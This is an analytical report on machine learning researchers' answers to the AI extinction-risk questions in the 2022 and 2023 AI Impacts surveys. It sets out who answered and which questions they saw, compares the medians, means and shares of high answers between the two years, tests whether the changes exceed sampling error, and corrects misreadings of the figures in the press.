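# Machine learning researchers' extinction-risk answers in the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys

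## The two surveys and the questions they asked about extinction

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends to people who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. Most of its questions are about timing, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry or write a bestselling novel. A smaller set is about the long-run consequences of advanced AI, including the chance that it leads to human extinction or something as bad. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the mean answer to one of the risk questions fell while the median stayed the same. Interpreting that fall requires knowing who answered and exactly what questions they saw.

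### Who ran the surveys and whom they invited

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, academics at Oxford and Yale. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 editions of two large machine learning conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June.

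The later rounds repeated the 2016 survey with additions. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the 2022 round, and its web page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), describes almost all of the questions as identical to those of 2016. The pool was everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Another team was preparing its own survey, so the two projects divided the pool at random, and AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people from its share. It accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

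The 2023 survey was much larger. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022, and expanded from two venues to six by adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. The 2,778 respondents, meaning people who answered at least one question, make up 15% of the working addresses, or 14% of all the addresses by this report's calculation. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing.

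The dates for the 2023 survey, 5 to 24 October, count from the day AI Impacts sent the first advance notices. Nobody could answer until 11 October, when AI Impacts invited two pilot groups of 1,003 people each. It offered one group a $50 reward, and that group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone and invited the remaining researchers on 15 October. Most of the 2023 answers therefore come from a window of nine or ten days, compared with more than seven weeks in 2022.

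*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of both surveys. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project.

The published results are limited because they compare the 2022 and 2023 groups as wholes and do not track how any one researcher's answer changed. Even if every 2022 respondent had answered again in 2023, they would have made up only 27% of the 2023 group (own arithmetic).

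### High-level machine intelligence and the four risk questions

The oldest risk question depends on AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what is adopted. Grace and colleagues adapted the idea from an earlier survey of experts, in which a machine had only to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and deliberately made it stricter. The wording has stayed the same since then, and respondents in 2022 saw the same text that AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) prints.

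In the **five-outcome question**, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then say how good or bad they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They do this by dividing 100% among five outcomes: extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing), good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". When people quote a risk estimate from this question, they mean the probability a respondent puts on the last outcome.

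The question gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent who is thinking of, say, a permanent worldwide tyranny can assign probability to that category too. The five numbers must add up to 100, so raising one means lowering at least one other.

In 2022, AI Impacts added two more direct questions to find out what people had in mind when they put probability on "extremely bad". In the **general extinction question**, respondents give a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power over what happens to them. The **loss-of-control question** has the same outcome but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". If somebody used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone,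 that would plausibly count under the general question, but it need not count as a failure to control the AI.

In 2023 AI Impacts kept both questions and added the **hundred-year question**, which repeats the general extinction question with the words "within the next 100 years" at the end. Neither 2022 question had a time limit.

The five-outcome question also differs from all three direct questions in asking respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. A researcher who thinks HLMI will probably never exist could therefore give a high figure on the five-outcome question and a low one on the general extinction question. The reverse is also possible, since an AI system might do enormous harm well before it could do every task better than people.

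The next table has the number of people who answered each question.

| Question | What the probability is for | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome | An "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 559 | 2,704 |
| General extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | The same outcome, from human inability to control advanced AI | 162 | 661 |
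| Hundred-year | As in the general extinction question, within 100 years | not asked | 655 |

Of these four, then, only three allow a comparison between 2022 and 2023. Only the five-outcome question goes back to 2016.

### Who received which question

AI Impacts kept the questionnaire short by giving each respondent a random selection of the questions, but every participant was supposed to reach the five-outcome question. In 2023, 2,704 of 2,778 respondents (97%) answered it. In 2022, 559 of 738 (76%) did, a lower share because many more people abandoned the survey partway that year (percentages are own arithmetic).

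*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the journal article, makes clear that the direct questions went to subsets of respondents and that nobody saw more than one. In 2022 the two direct questions together drew 311 answers, fewer than half the number of respondents. In 2023 the three drew 2,637, which is close to the whole sample. Grace and colleagues write that they set the size of each question's group in 2023 according to the question's importance and how much a larger sample would help. Very nearly half of the answers were to the general extinction question, and very nearly a quarter were to each of the others (own arithmetic).

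The one exception to this scheme was in 2022, when people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, or in a similar 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, got a slightly longer questionnaire. It contained the questions they had received the first time instead of a new random selection, because AI Impacts also wanted to compare the same people's answers over time.

Random assignment makes the groups within a single year alike except for chance. In 2022, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was higher than the median answer to the general extinction question, although the first question's outcome is a special case of the second's and so cannot be more probable. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference must come from chance or from something about the questions, not from AI Impacts steering the more worried researchers toward one of them. AI Impacts points out that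 the two sets of answers don't contradict each other, because they came from different people, who may disagree.

Random assignment does not control for differences between the two years' respondents, because researchers were not randomly assigned to the 2022 or 2023 survey. The two rounds drew on different publication years and, in part, different venues, and the people who chose to respond may also have differed.

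The groups also overlap within each year. Most respondents who got one of the direct questions also got the five-outcome question, so the 149 people who answered the general extinction question in 2022 are not a separate sample from the 559 who answered the five-outcome question. If the 2022 respondents were unusually pessimistic, that would affect the answers to all three questions, and agreement among those answers would be weaker confirmation than it looks.

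### Median, mean and the share at 10% or more

Three statistics come up again and again in reports of these surveys, and they can move separately. Suppose nine researchers answer a question about the probability of extinction. These answers are invented, in per cent, and run from lowest to highest:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 60

The **median** is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, here the fifth of nine, which is 5%. The **mean** is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, here 108 divided by 9, or 12%. The **share at 10% or more** is the percentage of respondents who answered at least 10%, here four of nine, or 44%.

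If the person who said 60 says 20 instead, the mean drops from 12% to about 7.6%, because that one answer made up a large part of the total. The median and the share of people answering at least 10% don't change. If one of the two people who said 10 then says 5, the share falls from 44% to 33%, while the mean falls only to 7% and the median stays at 5%. So a few people giving up very high answers can lower the mean, and a few people moving from 10% to just under it can lower the share, without changing the median in either case.

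People favour round numbers in the survey answers, as in the invented ones, and 10 is a popular choice. The share can therefore change a lot depending on whether it includes those who said exactly 10. Among the nine original answers, four are at least 10, but only two are more than 10. Grace and colleagues label their chart of these shares "10% or higher", but a sentence in their text describes the same figures as the portion of respondents who gave a chance greater than 10%. The chart's label, which matches the wording of the abstract, is the one to follow.

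A 5% median also does not mean that researchers agree on 5%. Only one person in nine gave that answer in the invented set. In 2022, a quarter of those who answered the five-outcome question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

### What happened between the rounds

The 2022 survey closed about four months before ChatGPT appeared, and the first 2023 invitations went out a little over ten months after it. Grace and colleagues describe the time before the 2023 survey as an eventful year, citing ChatGPT, two open letters on AI safety and the first moves by governments toward regulation. One of the government documents they cite, a US executive order, is dated 30 October 2023, six days after the survey closed, so it cannot have affected any answer. In the preprint, they also mention GPT-4 and rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

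Some of the people who answered in October 2023 may well have known the 2022 results. AI Impacts lists citations of the 2022 survey during 2023 in the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, *Vox* and *Politico*, among others, and the 2023 invitation emails linked to the earlier surveys.

Four public events are the ones that matter most for the comparison:

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that brought large language models (systems that generate text after training on very large amounts of it) to a mass audience.
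- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **22 March 2023.** This is the date on *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as many academic researchers.

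## Reading the change from the medians, means and shares

Of the three questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, only the five-outcome question has published figures that fell. The share of its respondents who put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean answer fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, and the medians of the two direct questions did not change either.

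The table below has the results for every risk question. The 2022 figures are from the results page that AI Impacts published that summer. The 2023 medians and means are from the AI Impacts page on the later survey, and the 2023 shares are from the journal article by Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Share at 10% or more, 2022 | Share at 10% or more, 2023 |
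|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% | 48% | 38% |
| General extinction | 5% | 5% | no figure printed | 16.2% | no figure printed (below 50%) | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | 10% | 10% | no figure printed | 19.4% | no figure printed (at least 50%) | 51% |
| Hundred-year | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14.4% | not asked | 41% |

Four of the 2022 cells have no exact figure. AI Impacts reported only medians for the two direct questions that year, and Grace and colleagues later charted the 2022 means as bars without printing the values. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could calculate the missing figures.

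The loss-of-control question drew higher answers than the general extinction question in both surveys, and in 2023 its median, mean and share were all higher. As one would expect, the hundred-year question had a lower mean and a lower share than the same question without a time limit.

### What the 2022 medians imply about the missing shares

The 2022 medians limit how large the missing shares can have been. On the general extinction question, 149 people answered, so the median was the 75th answer in order of size, which was 5%. At most the 74 people above it, or 49.7% of the group (own arithmetic), can have said 10% or more. In 2023 the share was 47%. Among the people who answered, the share can therefore have fallen by at most about three points, far less than the ten-point fall on the five-outcome question. It could also have risen by a lot, because the published figures give no minimum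 for the 2022 share.

On the loss-of-control question, by contrast, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more could have risen by only about one point, but it could have fallen by much more. The 2022 median was 10%, so at least half of that group answered 10% or more, and 51% did in 2023.

The unchanged medians on these two questions are weak evidence that researchers' views of extinction risk were stable. They rule out a large fall on one question and a large rise on the other, but with only 149 and 162 answers in 2022, sampling error makes even those limits uncertain.

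### How the median stayed at 5% while the share fell ten points

If 100 people answered the five-outcome question in the published proportions and their answers were sorted from lowest to highest, the median would fall between the 50th and 51st answers.

Of every 100 respondents in 2022, 25 said 0%, 27 gave an answer above 0% but below 10%, and 48 said 10% or more. In order from lowest answer to highest, the first person to say at least 10% is the 53rd, just past the middle. The median answer was 5%.

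The published cut-offs for 2023 are slightly different. AI Impacts reports that 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, so about 42 people in the line of 100 answered below 5%. Another 20 answered at least 5% but less than 10%, and the last 38 answered 10% or more, so the first person to say at least 10% is now the 63rd. The middle of the line falls between places 43 and 62, and the median answer was again 5%.

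Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell by ten percentage points, from just under half to well under half. The median answer was 5% in both years.

Heaping makes the median insensitive here. Few people give answers such as 7% or 8%, so the median is unlikely to land between 5% and 10%. If the answers in that range had been spread evenly, the median would have dropped visibly, from a little under 10% in 2022 to about 7% in 2023. These figures are this report's own calculation and assume that a similar number of people were in the range in both years.

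The 2022 median was 5%, but it was very close to being 10%. About 268 of the 559 answers (48%) were 10% or more, so another dozen people saying 10% instead of 5% would have doubled the median. In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 answers were 10% or more, and more than 300 people would have had to switch to 10% to have the same effect (own arithmetic). The share answering 10% or more was two percentage points short of moving the median in 2022 and twelve points short in 2023.

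This makes the median an uneven measure of change. A two-point rise in the share answering 10% or more would have raised the median from 5% to 10%, while the actual ten-point fall left it at 5%. Even if every 2023 respondent who said 10% or more had said 5% instead, the median would still have been 5%, because 58% of respondents would still have been at 5% or above.

The same thing can happen in the other direction. On the general extinction question, the 2023 share was only three points short of a half. In the 2024 round, the median was 10%, while the mean had risen only about two points, to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

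### The people who answered 0%

In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 0% on the five-outcome question. Grace and colleagues do not report the matching figure for 2023, but they do report that 64% of respondents gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a probability above zero. So at most 36% gave the extremely bad outcome 0%. The true figure is probably lower, because some of that 36% will have given 0% only to the extremely good outcome.

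The share answering 0% could therefore have grown by up to eleven points, or it could have shrunk. The share answering below 10% grew from 52% to 62%, but the published percentages don't show which answers account for the increase. If they were mostly 0%, more researchers were dismissing the possibility of extinction, whereas answers of 5% would mean that researchers still took it seriously but thought it less likely.

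### What the fall in the mean adds

A small shift in answers around 10% could account for the whole ten-point fall in the share of respondents answering at least 10%. If a tenth of respondents had answered exactly 10% in 2022, and similar people had answered 5% in 2023 while all other answers stayed the same, the share would have fallen by ten points but the mean by only half a point. Even if that tenth had answered 0% in 2023, the mean would have fallen by only one point (own arithmetic).

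The mean fell by about five points. Most of that drop must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the high answers.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the average among answers of 10% or more (own arithmetic). In 2022, 27% of respondents answered above 0% but below 10%. If their answers averaged 5%, they contributed about 1.4 points of the 14% mean. The 48% who said 10% or more contributed the other 12.6 points, so their average answer was about 26%. In 2023, the 20% of respondents who answered from 5% to just under 10% contributed at least one point of the 9% mean. That leaves at most eight points for the 38% who said 10% or more, so their average answer was no more than about 21%. The published means are whole numbers, which could shift each average by a point or so, too little to account for the difference. So a smaller share of respondents answered 10% or more in 2023,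 and those who did gave lower figures on average.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every 2022 respondent's answer, and 9% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. Their answers account for at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean. One person answering 10% instead of 50% lowers the mean as much as eight people answering 5% instead of 10%. A comparable count for 2023 would show directly how much of the fall came from the top of the range, but neither the results page nor the journal article includes one.

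The top of the range is better documented for the general extinction question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared 241 language models' answers to the question with the 1,321 human answers from 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) was 23 percentage points. So about one researcher in twenty said 70% or more, and their answers contribute at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean (own arithmetic). High answers like these raise the mean to more than three times the median of 5%.

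The mean and the share both fell. Neither fall would be very convincing alone, but the mean fell too far to be explained merely by people moving from 10% to 5%.

### Where the probability went

The five numbers add up to 100, so when "extremely bad" fell, the total for the other four outcomes rose by the same amount. The next table shows all five.

| Outcome | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Change in mean (points) |
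|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% | −1 |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% | +3 |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% | +1 |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% | −5 |

The 2022 means add up to 99 because of rounding. The medians don't have to add up to 100, since the person in the middle for one outcome is usually not the person in the middle for another.

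Grace and colleagues describe the change as a slight fall in the mean probability of extreme outcomes, good or bad. That description fits the extremely good outcome, whose mean fell from 24% to 23%, though with rounding the true fall could be close to zero. It understates the fall for the extremely bad outcome, from 14% to 9%, or roughly a third.

The share lost by the two extreme outcomes went to the other three, in about equal parts to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral", with a little to "on balance bad". The answers therefore moved partly towards the middle. They also moved partly towards optimism, though the total for the two good outcomes rose only from 50% to 52%, while the total for the two bad ones fell from 31% to 27% (own arithmetic). These figures would fit a researcher who was worried about extinction in 2022 and expected a merely bad result in 2023, or one who became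 neutral.

Grace and colleagues write in their caption to the chart of these results that the means shifted away from the extremes and the medians did not. The medians of the two extreme outcomes did stay the same, but the medians of the other three each rose by five points. Those three medians also moved closer to their means, as one would expect if fewer people put most of their 100% on a single outcome. The unchanged 5% median is thus something of an exception within its question, and the heaping described above explains it.

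A respondent's probability for an "extremely bad" outcome doesn't by itself show whether they were an optimist or a pessimist overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these net optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Those 48% were about a third of all respondents and more than half of everyone who gave that outcome at least 5% (own arithmetic). Among the net pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

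### "At least 10%" and "greater than 10%"

If the 2022 share included respondents who answered exactly 10% and the 2023 share excluded them, that difference alone could explain the ten-point fall.

The 48% and the 38% use the same threshold. AI Impacts describes the 48% as people who gave "at least" a 10% chance, and Grace and colleagues use the same words for the 38%. Their phrase "greater than 10%" is from a sentence on the three direct questions, where the shares range from 41% to 51%.

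The published median proves that the phrase is a mistake for one of those three. The popular science site IFLScience gives the unrounded top of the range as 51.4%, or about 340 of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control question. If 340 people had said more than 10%, the median, which is the 331st answer, would also have been more than 10%. The median was exactly 10%, so the 51% must include people who said exactly 10% (own arithmetic).

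The article's appendix has a second problem of this kind, which is harder to repair. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median answer of the respondents who had thought more is 5%. They cannot both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median is also above 10%. Reading "more than" as "at least" doesn't resolve this, since the median would still be at least 10%. It is safer not to use these shares until someone recalculates them from the raw answers.

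### Misreadings of the figures

The most common mistakes come from confusing one statistic with another. IFLScience reported that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" and gave the same mean for the hundred-year question, but both figures are medians. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. Someone who compared that 5% with the 2022 mean of 14% would wrongly conclude that the estimates had fallen sharply.

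A worse mistake is to read the median as a percentage of people. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post comparing several expert surveys, says that the 2016 survey covered 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". AI Impacts invited 1,634 people, most of whom never responded, and the 5% was the median respondent's probability. The misreading makes concern seem limited to a small fringe, but at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. AI Impacts warned against this misreading in March 2023, noting that nearly half of the 2022 respondents gave 10% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, though critical of the survey, correctly reports that half of the respondents predicted a probability of 5% or more.

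The abstract of the 2023 results gives a range of 38% to 51% across four questions, which AI Impacts described more loosely on its blog as "a third to a half" of participants. Only the 38% is from the same question as the 48% from 2022. Because 48% lies inside the range, a reader may wrongly conclude that nothing changed. The 47% and the 51% are from the two repeated direct questions, for which there is no exact 2022 share, and the 41% is from a new question.

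Mixing the questions can also make a fall look like a rise. In a list of polls kept by the campaign group PauseAI, the 2022 entry has a 14% probability of "really bad outcomes", and the 2023 entry directly below it has an average "between 14 and 19.4%". These numbers are correct, but the first is the mean for the five-outcome question and the others are the means for the three direct questions. The 2023 mean for the five-outcome question was 9%, which isn't on the list.

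In 2023 the five-outcome question and the general extinction question had the same median, 5%, and most people who answered the second had also answered the first. But the means were 9% and 16.2% respectively, and the shares of answers at 10% or more were 38% and 47%. That nine-point difference in shares, between two questions about the same danger asked in the same month, is almost as large as the ten-point difference between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

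## Testing whether the change is larger than sampling error

If AI Impacts had surveyed two random groups of researchers in the same week, their answers would still have differed a little. Some of the ten-point fall on the five-outcome question could therefore be sampling error, the difference that arises by chance from who is in each sample. The fall is more than four times the typical chance difference. Changes on the two direct questions are harder to judge because so few people answered them in 2022.

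### The fall in the share

The **standard error** of a percentage is roughly how far a random sample's percentage tends to be from the whole population's. For a proportion p based on n answers, it is the square root of p × (1 − p) ÷ n. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

In 2022, 48% of 559 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The standard error of that percentage is √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. In 2023, the figure was 38% of 2,704 people, with a standard error of 0.9 points. All standard errors, intervals and detection rates in this section are this report's own calculations.

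The difference between two independent estimates has a larger standard error than either estimate. That standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is 2.3 points. The observed fall of ten points is 4.3 times as large.

About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The 95% interval for the fall therefore extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, on either side of the estimate, from 5.5 to 14.5 points. If researchers' views had not changed, a gap this large in either direction would occur in one or two of every 100,000 pairs of surveys.

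Rounding makes little difference. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives an unrounded 2023 share of 37.8%, so even if the 2022 share was as low as 47.5%, the fall was 9.7 points, which is still more than four standard errors.

Chance would be unlikely to produce a gap of 4.3 standard errors, even if this comparison gets attention only because the answers changed. AI Impacts asked dozens of questions in both years, and if someone made a hundred comparisons between two identical populations, about five would differ significantly at the usual 95% level by luck. The chance that even one of the hundred would show a gap this large is only about one or two in a thousand.

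Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2022 survey. Ten times as many answers in 2023 would have reduced the margin of error only from 4.5 points to 4.2.

### The fall in the mean

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. Grace and colleagues show standard errors for the five-outcome means as error bars but don't give the numbers. A useful limit can be calculated without them.

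Every answer lies between 0 and 100, so for a given mean, the standard deviation is largest when everyone answers either 0 or 100. The 2022 mean of 14% would then come from 14% of people answering 100 and the rest answering 0, which gives a standard deviation of √(14 × 86), or 34.7 points. For the 2023 mean of 9%, the maximum is √(9 × 91), or 28.6 points.

Dividing the largest possible standard deviations by the square roots of the sample sizes, 559 and 2,704, gives standard errors of 1.5 and 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference is 1.6, so the five-point fall is 3.2 standard errors. Rounding could have exaggerated the fall. But the 2022 mean was at least 13.5% and the preprint gives the 2023 mean as 9.0%, so the fall was at least 4.4 points, or 2.9 standard errors.

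The real spread must have been much smaller than this. If 14% of respondents in 2022 had answered 100% and the rest 0%, only 14% would have answered 10% or more, but 48% did. The general extinction question gives a better estimate of the spread, because the preprint includes its standard deviations, which were 22 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023. If the five-outcome answers had a similar spread, the standard error of the difference would be about one point and the fall would be nearly five standard errors.

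Grace and colleagues also describe a fall in the mean probability of extremely good outcomes, but the evidence for it is much weaker. That mean went from 24% to 23%. The standard error of the change is two points with the largest possible spread of answers and one point with half that spread, so the fall could easily be chance.

### The two direct questions

In 2022, 149 researchers answered the general extinction question and 162 answered the loss-of-control question, and about half of each group answered 10% or more. Because these samples are small, the standard error of the change in that share from 2022 to 2023 is 4.3 percentage points for the general question and 4.4 for the loss-of-control question, so the 95% margins are about 8.5 points either way.

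With a margin this wide, a real change can go undetected. The **power** of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Suppose the true share on the general extinction question fell by ten points, the same as the observed fall on the five-outcome question. The observed fall would have to be larger than 8.5 points to count as detected. With a standard error of 4.3 points, that would happen about 64% of the time. The figure for the loss-of-control question is 63%. A real ten-point fall on either question would therefore go undetected about one time in three, compared with about one time in a hundred on the five-outcome question.

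The 2022 survey again had too few answers. With about 230 answers to the general extinction question that year instead of 149, the test would have had 80% power.

The unchanged medians add little evidence. The median on the general extinction question implies that the observed share fell by no more than about three points, but the margin of error is 8.5 points, so the true fall could have been as much as 11 points.

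The means are more informative. A table in the preprint lists the 2022 means with their standard deviations, which fills two of the gaps in the results table above.

| Question | Mean 2022 (standard deviation) | Mean 2023 (standard deviation) | Change in mean (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction | 15.7% (22.1) | 16.2% (23.0) | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| Loss-of-control | 20.5% (26.2) | 19.4% (26.0) | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.4 |

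The mean answer to the general extinction question rose slightly. The interval for that question excludes a fall of five points, while the interval for the loss-of-control question barely includes one.

The two results come from different people, so they can be combined. Weighting the more precise result more heavily gives a combined fall of 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 2.7. If the true mean had fallen by five points on both questions, the combined test would have detected it about nine times in ten.

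The answers to the direct questions rule out a fall in the mean as large as the one on the five-outcome question, but a fall of two or three points remains possible. Grace and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 results for each question as very similar, and the spread of the answers supports this. In both years, the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentile answers) was 19 points for the general extinction question and 29 points for the loss-of-control question.

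The five-outcome mean fell by about 4.8 points more than the combined mean of the direct questions, and this gap is probably not due to chance. Its standard error is about 2.2 points, assuming the largest possible spread for the five-outcome answers and treating the two changes as independent. Both assumptions probably overstate the standard error, the second because most people who answered a direct question also answered the five-outcome question, and someone who is pessimistic on one is likely to be pessimistic on the other. The gap is therefore at least two standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference but much weaker than the evidence that the five-outcome answers fell.

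### Yuen's test and what the authors tested

Grace and colleagues tested some changes between 2022 and 2023 for statistical significance, but only in the forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones. An appendix table has 39 of these tests, none for a risk question. All of them use the answers of people who estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 50% likely.

The difference was significant at the 5% level for 13 of the 39 forecasts, when about two would be expected by chance. All 13 moved earlier. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 12.5 years earlier, with an interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

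Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of Yuen's test, which compares the trimmed means of two groups. A trimmed mean is the average of the answers that remain after removing a fixed percentage, commonly 20%, from each end of the ranking. To calculate the standard error, the test replaces each removed answer with the nearest remaining one. The bootstrap version estimates chance variation by repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers themselves instead of relying on a textbook distribution.

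Trimming was almost unavoidable for the timing forecasts because a single extremely large answer would make an ordinary mean useless. Some respondents wrote that a milestone would never happen, and Grace and colleagues recorded those answers as 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data.

Risk answers can't go above 100%, so no single answer can shift the mean as much. But the minority of very high answers still makes the ordinary mean vary more from sample to sample, and a trimmed mean would usually vary less. In the invented set of nine answers used earlier (0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60), removing one answer from each end lowers the mean from 12% to 6.9%. Changing the 60 to 20 wouldn't change the trimmed mean.

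A trimmed mean would also be less likely than the median to jump between round numbers, as the median did on the general extinction question in the 2024 round.

A 20% trim would have the drawback of discarding the answers of all the most worried researchers, because it removes the highest fifth as well as the lowest. These include the 9% of respondents who answered 50% or more in 2022 and the one in ten who, by the preprint's count, answered 25% or more in 2023. The lowest fifth removed from the 2022 data would be all zeros, since a quarter of respondents that year answered 0% on the five-outcome question.

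Much of the fall in the mean probably came from the highest answers, which Yuen's test trims before comparing means. The test would show whether the middle three-fifths of researchers had become less worried. The ordinary mean, or the share of answers above some high threshold, is better for finding out whether fewer researchers now think extinction is likely.

### The assumption of random sampling

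These calculations all assume that each year's respondents were a random sample from the same population of researchers. If that is wrong, the standard errors leave out some of the uncertainty.

Some departures from the assumption would make the intervals too wide. If some researchers answered in both years, the two samples would be more alike than independent samples, so chance differences between them would be smaller. The formulas also treat the population as unlimited, but the respondents were a noticeable fraction of the researchers AI Impacts invited, which slightly reduces the sampling error.

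Bias is a more serious problem because standard errors don't include it. AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023, and in both years most of the people it invited didn't respond. If the respondents in one year were more worried than the researchers they were supposed to represent, a larger sample of the same kind would have the same bias. Differences in bias between the two years would have to account for about 5.5 points of the ten-point fall in the share for the interval around that fall to reach zero.

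## Checking whether different people were asked or answered

In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from more venues than in 2022 and offered them money, and far fewer of them quit partway through the survey. Any of these differences could have lowered the share of respondents answering 10% or more on the five-outcome question, even if no researcher had become less worried. Unless a source is named, the bounds and weighted averages in this section are this report's calculations.

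### From two venues to six

The 2022 survey invited a random half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors. That half differs from the other only by chance, so the split introduces no systematic bias. The four venues added in 2023 matter more, because their authors may have different views. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a page of replies to criticisms of the survey's methods, ranks ICLR with NeurIPS and ICML, but describes AAAI and IJCAI as often considered "tier 1.5" and as covering a wider range of AI topics.

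Grace and colleagues accept that the new venues could make the two years less comparable. They respond that the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, seemed to have very similar opinions to the full sample. The supporting table in their appendix contains only timing forecasts. It lists, for 38 milestones, how far apart the two groups were on the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each one. The gap was less than seven months for 35 of them. Grace and colleagues were more cautious in the preprint, claiming similarity only "where we checked". Neither version compares the two groups' answers on risk.

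Agreement about timing is weak evidence of agreement about risk. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents, but both groups gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Two groups could likewise agree on timing and differ on risk.

Suppose the 58% of 2023 respondents from the original venues had answered as the 2022 respondents did, with 48% of them giving an answer of 10% or more. For the overall share to be 38%, only about 24% of the other respondents could have given such an answer, which is half the rate.

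The mean makes this even less likely. If the original-venue authors still had a mean of 14%, the others would need a mean of about 2% to bring the overall figure down to 9%. But if 24% of a group answer at least 10%, the group's mean is at least 2.4%, even if everyone else answers 0%. The two requirements contradict each other, unless rounding explains the difference.

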